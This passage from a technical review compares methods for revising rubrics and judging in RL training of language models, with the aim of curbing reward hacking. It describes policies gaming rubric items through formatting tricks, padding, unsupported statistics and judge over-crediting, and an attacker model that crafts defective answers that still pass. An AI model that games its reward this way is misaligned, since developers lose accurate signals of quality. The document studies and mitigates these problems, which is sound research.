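In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens when the rubrics stay the same. They trained Qwen3-8B on model-written medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to the hard HealthBench prompts using the physicians' criteria. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, reaching 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

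By steps 400 to 600, the medical policy was earning 98% of the available reward on its training prompts. Answers in a GRPO group then score nearly alike, and the few remaining differences can have too much influence. If 15 of 16 answers get full marks and the last one misses a single item, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −√15, or about −3.9, whether it missed the dose or a heading.

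The longer an item stays fixed, the more chance the policy also has to learn a superficial way of satisfying it. Many rubrics repeat generic items such as "well-organized", and a policy can satisfy that item on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary. Training can also produce new faults that the rubric doesn't cover. *EvoRS* gives the example of unsupported statistics. Adding an item about evidence may not be enough, because an answer with this fault can still score well overall.

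### Repairing the rubric before training

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) refines a rubric by comparing strong, varied answers, so that its items separate excellent answers from good ones. A rubric needs such items late in training, when most of the policy's answers already meet the basic requirements.

RubricArmor, a method from Yang and colleagues, revises a rubric by searching for bad answers that get full marks. In each round, an attacker model writes an answer that should meet every item but has a serious defect. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model call confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer model agrees that the other valid items are intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and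 stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

For example, an answer could meet all seven items of the bicarbonate rubric but also say that no further blood tests are needed. If the attacker found this answer, the repair model could add an item for repeating the blood tests. Rubricon's negative probing works in a similar way, but it doesn't check that the repair catches the bad answer. Neither of RubricArmor's acceptance tests scores a good answer, so an overly strict item can be accepted if the reviewer misses it.

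*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on removing needless items. The method starts with an empty rubric and tests each proposed item on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the item, then makes the smallest edit that causes it to fail. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can that fails the item, then edits it to meet the item. The item is added only if a comparison model prefers the answer that meets it in both pairs.

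The second pair matters because removing material can damage an answer even when the rubric item asking for it is unnecessary. For example, the bicarbonate rubric requires the patient's carbon dioxide and bicarbonate levels, which the dose calculation doesn't use. Deleting these levels from an answer built around them might leave a gap, but adding them to a good answer without them should not improve it. Without the second pair, average accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs fell from 79.2% to 76.1%.

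Comparing answers also reveals harmful items that look sensible. The researchers had a model add one such item to each rubric in a set from HealthBench, then asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether the original or the altered rubric was better. It was right 40% of the time when it read the rubrics, and 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

The paper also proves that this kind of comparison predicts which rubric will train the better policy, assuming that training produces a policy that meets every item while otherwise changing as little as possible. A policy that earns points through judge errors breaks this assumption, so the proof does not cover that kind of hacking.

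Both teams also trained policies on the repaired rubrics. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length.

| Rubrics used in training | RubricArmor study, Qwen2.5-3B | RubricArmor study, Qwen3-4B | Rubrics on Trial study, Qwen2.5-3B | Rubrics on Trial study, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.6 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 40.2 |
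| Written from the prompt alone | 18.2 | 41.7 | 18.8 | 42.2 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 22.8 | 41.9 | 19.4 | 43.7 |
| RubricArmor | 24.3 | 42.4 | – | – |
| Rubrics on Trial | – | – | 20.6 | 44.0 |

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did better than those trained with the unrepaired ones, but the advantage was small for the stronger model. The two new methods beat *Chasing the Tail* by at most 1.5 points, but on the smaller model the score for *Chasing the Tail* differed by 3.4 points between the studies. The studies used different rubric writers, which may explain part of that difference.

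Neither study measured reward hacking directly. With Qwen2.5-7B, *Chasing the Tail* had slightly higher uncorrected win rates than RubricArmor but lower win rates after correction for length and style. This suggests that RubricArmor's policy relied less on long or heavily formatted answers, which is indirect evidence of less hacking.

### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

A rubric writer can't foresee every fault, so some methods use the policy's own answers to find new ones. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025) adds rubric items by comparing the current policy's answers with those from earlier versions. *DR Tulu*, which trains models to write research reports, bases rubric items on search results and adds new ones based on the policy's current answers.

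*EvoRS* tests whether this kind of revision reduces hacking by training Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay with several reward systems, including the one from *DR Tulu*. Before comparing the methods, the researchers defined which patterns count as reward hacking, then checked every output for them without knowing which method had produced it. Three stronger judges scored quality.

| Reward | Writing: hacking | Writing: quality | Roleplay: hacking | Roleplay: quality |
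|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 54.9 | 6.1% | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 13.8% | 56.3 | 7.4% | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 14.7% | 56.5 | 8.5% | 60.0 |
| *DR Tulu*'s added items | 11.0% | 56.2 | 9.6% | 59.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 57.0 | 5.3% | 65.7 |

Compared with the fixed rubrics, *DR Tulu*'s method reduced hacking in writing but increased it in roleplay, and it didn't improve quality in either. The test may be unfair, since the method was designed for research reports, where searches can supply facts. But the test still shows that adding rubric items based on the policy's answers doesn't reliably reduce hacking.

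EvoRS can also change how the reward turns verdicts into a score. For example, it can subtract a penalty for unsupported statistics instead of adding one more item to an average. Every five steps, a designer model examines recent answers and their scores, diagnoses a fault in the reward and proposes several changes. The system rescores the same answers under each proposal and keeps the current reward if no proposal does better. When the researchers allowed changes only to the criteria, roleplay quality fell from 65.7 to 61.2, so most of EvoRS's gain in roleplay depended on being able to change the scoring too.

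*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer together with the policy. Both are versions of one base model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics for the same prompt. A judge scores every answer under every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score.

The rubric writer is also rewarded for producing rubrics that spread the answers' scores apart, have items that differ in meaning, resemble the physicians' rubric, and help the policy revise its answers to score higher under the physicians' rubric. Rewarding spread alone is risky, because a rubric that rewards only length can separate answers very well. The two criteria based on the physicians' rubric help prevent this.

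The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with and without the physicians' rubrics. The next table gives the share of available points on two medical tests and the score on FollowBench, the instruction-following benchmark.

| Training | HealthBench, hard prompts | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation of another model's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
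| Then fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then *Online Rubrics Elicitation* | 8.0 | 38.7 | 23.7 |
| Then EvoRubrics, without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Then EvoRubrics, with physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy still improved on HealthBench but scored well below the original model on the other two tests. The rubric writer had apparently become too specialised in what the training prompts reward. Ding and colleagues warn that training the policy and the rubric writer from one base model can amplify biases they share.

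The very low scores for *Online Rubrics Elicitation* probably reflect a failed run more than the method's usual performance. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 37.7 on HealthBench, close to the 38.3 for fixed rubrics written by physicians. Each experiment ran only once. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged responses in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gains could come from judge errors that the policy learned to trigger.

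### MetaRubric, step by step

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) combines rubric revision with stricter judging. It first measures how often a judge credits an answer for something it doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 credited answers to remove everything that met a particular rubric item but keep the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the item in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%. In one example, a rubric requires the answer to ask where a patient lives, and the judge passes an answer that only mentions that guidelines vary by region.

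Before training, a model pairs each prompt with a second version that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60. Each version has its own rubric, so the policy can't satisfy both rubrics with the same generic answer. Training then runs in stages, and the rubrics stay fixed within each stage.

During a stage, the judge gives each item three scores from 0 to 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the evidence backs it up. The item's credit is the lowest of the three scores. If an answer promises to explain why the first bicarbonate dose is partial but never does, coverage is 0 and so is the credit. An answer that recommends 400 mEq fully covers the dose but should get 0 for satisfaction.

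The judge also scores how well the evidence supports the whole answer, and its quality, which is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. The reward is

reward = min(rubric score, overall support) × (1 + quality) / 2 + 0.3 × quiz score

For the quiz score, a small model reads only the policy's answer and takes a multiple-choice test on facts from the reference material. The researchers kept questions that this model got wrong before seeing the policy's answer.

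This example leaves out the quiz. The answer with the wrong dose scored 0.81 under the ordinary weighted sum. If its overall support is 0.5 and its quality is 0.8, its reward falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The shorter answer with the correct dose keeps its 0.68 if both of its scores are 1.

At the end of a stage, MetaRubric adjusts the weights of the rubric items. It groups similar items across prompts and compares each group's failure rate with the average. If the policy fails items in one group 60% of the time and the average is 40%, that group's weights rise by about 2%. MetaRubric limits the total change to about 20% so that optional items can't become more important than essential ones.

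A model then rewrites an unclear item using one of the policy's answers. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric accepts the new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on 20 other cases by more than 0.02 and a reviewer finds that the requirement hasn't changed. By the end of training, the method had changed 45% of the HealthBench items.

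On the accuracy part of the hard HealthBench prompts, MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's score from 8.8 to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. On PubMedQA, which has an answer key, the model reached 78.4% with MetaRubric and 72.4% with GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.3 on HealthBench and 76.6% on PubMedQA without MetaRubric. A developer might get much of the benefit by changing the algorithm instead of the rubrics.

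The revisions helped in MetaRubric. Freezing the items and their weights lowered the HealthBench score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. But when Fan and Yoon trained a new policy with the final rubrics from the start, the policy reached only 9.0. EvoRS found the same in roleplay, where using the final reward system from the start gave 60.6, slightly below the original model. The revisions seem to correct the policy's current faults without producing a better rubric in general. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

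### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout keeps the rubric's wording but ignores a random 30% or 50% of the items for each prompt at each training step, always keeping at least three. All the answers in a GRPO group share the same selection, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge already checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

The idea is to make it risky for the policy to rely on any single item. Let *u* be an answer's lead over its group's average under the full rubric, in weighted points. For each item, let *w* be the weight and *d* the difference between the answer's verdict and the group's average verdict. If training ignores each item with probability *f*, the answer's lead has

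average = (1 − f)u

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ(wd)²

Suppose that *f* is 0.5 and two answers each lead by one point. The first gets its whole lead from one item, so its lead is one point half the time and zero otherwise. The second gains 0.1 points on each of ten items, so its lead usually stays between about 0.3 and 0.7. Both leads average 0.5, but the first is a much noisier signal, which should slow the policy's progress toward a trick that satisfies one item. The researchers present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

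By the same reasoning, dropout should do little to reduce padding. A long answer that mentions many topics gains a little on many items, so its signal is as steady as a generally better answer's.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's, and the overclaim rate is the share of items that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. All rows except the first are averages over steps 400 to 600.

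| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late score from the stronger judge | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim rate | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Training reward | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

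Dropout slowed the decline, especially in science, but did not prevent it. Using the full rubric and stopping at the best checkpoint would have worked better than using dropout and training to the end (67.5 compared with 57.4 in science). Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop training.

The medical gains may also be partly chance. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with half the medical items dropped had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the medical gain in the table. Dropping 60% of the items did worse than dropping none.

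Rubrics often contain several items that check nearly the same thing, so a trick can still earn points when only one of them is dropped. A version called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops them together. It raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Giving more weight to items that separated the current answers had the opposite effect. The late medical score fell to 27.0 and the overclaim rate rose to 42.2%. The researchers suggest that the extra weight goes to the items the policy is learning to exploit. If so, EvoRubrics' reward for spreading scores apart carries a similar risk.

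### Training without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. Like the self-internalization gap, the method depends on how much better a model answers when it can read the rubric. On medical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B met 33% of the weighted criteria without the rubric and 78% with it.

The method uses two copies of the model. The student receives only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights never change, receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Each token gets its own training signal, whereas GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer.

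This method raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, averaged over four models and two tests per field. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, and needed about a million judge calls for the medical run. With a stronger judge, GRPO matched this method in medicine and beat it in science, scoring 39.2 compared with 35.9.

The researchers also had a model extract and check the factual claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 300 HealthBench prompts.

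| Model | Claims per answer | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 5 false claims per answer before training, 17 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation. Removing the judge avoided much of the increase, but the answers still became less accurate. One possible reason is that the teacher can take specific facts from the rubric, while the student has to produce equally specific answers from memory.

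Self-distillation prevents the policy from exploiting a training judge's errors, but it can't correct an error in the rubric. If an item requires 400 mEq of bicarbonate, the teacher will steer the student toward that dose. If the rubric omits repeat blood tests, the teacher will recommend them only if the model would have done so without the rubric. The student also can't surpass the teacher, and in medicine it gained only about a fifth as much as the model gained from reading the rubric.

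### What each remedy adds

The next table compares which problem each method addresses, what outside information it uses and how researchers measured the trained policies.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Outside information | Who or what scored the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chasing the Tail* | Omissions that matter among strong answers | The strong answers it compares | GPT-4.1, in other researchers' tests |
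| RubricArmor | Omissions and loose wording | None | GPT-4.1 |
| Rubrics on Trial | Needless items and omissions | None | GPT-4.1 |
| *Online Rubrics Elicitation* | Omissions | A stronger model's comparisons | The training judge, in other researchers' tests |
| *DR Tulu* | Omissions | Search results | Three stronger judges, in other researchers' tests |
| EvoRS | Omissions and faulty scoring | The designer model's knowledge | Three stronger judges and a check for known tricks |
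| EvoRubrics | Omissions and tied scores | Physicians' rubrics, in the full version | The training judge, partly with physicians' rubrics |
| MetaRubric | Judge error and loose wording | Physicians' rubrics and reference answers | A stronger judge and an answer key |
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that satisfy single items | None | A stronger judge with different rubrics |
| Self-distillation | Judge error | None beyond the rubric | A stronger judge |

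None of these results comes from people comparing the trained policies' answers. The strongest evidence is MetaRubric's score on PubMedQA, because it doesn't depend on a judge. The weakest is a score from the training judge, which may repeat the errors it made in training.

A developer could combine several of these methods, since some change the rubric and others change the judging, but no study has tested the most obvious combinations. A stronger judge addresses wrong credits more directly than dropout does, and measuring precision addresses padding more directly.

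### Is a changing rubric just a moving target?

GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the rubric can change between steps without making those comparisons unfair. The objection that a changing rubric gives the policy no stable goal is therefore fairly weak for GRPO. Rubric Dropout changes the scored items at every step, and its policies still earned nearly the full reward. A sceptic could also object that a model with the same blind spots writes each new version of the rubric.

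Answers in a GRPO group need comparable scoring, but MetaRubric partly breaks this rule by grouping answers to both versions of a prompt, even though each version has its own rubric. If one version is harder, its answers can get negative advantages even when they are good for that version.

A changing rubric also makes the reward curve hard to interpret, because a score of 0.7 may mean something different 100 steps later, so developers need a separate, fixed test. The larger danger is that the rubric gradually changes to suit whatever the policy already does. MetaRubric guards against this by checking each revision against the original requirement. Mei and colleagues had no such check when their policy wrote its own rubrics, and its scores collapsed in the fourth round.

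The second part of the objection is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to every fault. A policy's answers provide new information even when the same model revises the rubric, because they show which faults occur. RubricArmor, for example, used one model to write, attack and repair its rubrics. If the policy begins to praise itself or add unsupported statistics, the rubric writer will probably recognise the problem when shown an example.

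Revising the rubric won't correct a mistake that the rubric writer shares with the policy, such as the wrong bicarbonate dose, even if the writer is shown an answer containing it. MetaRubric's reference panel has this weakness too, since GPT-5.4-mini judges the answers, proposes the new wording, reviews it and serves as the panel. The only information from outside that model comes from the physicians' rubrics and the reference answers.
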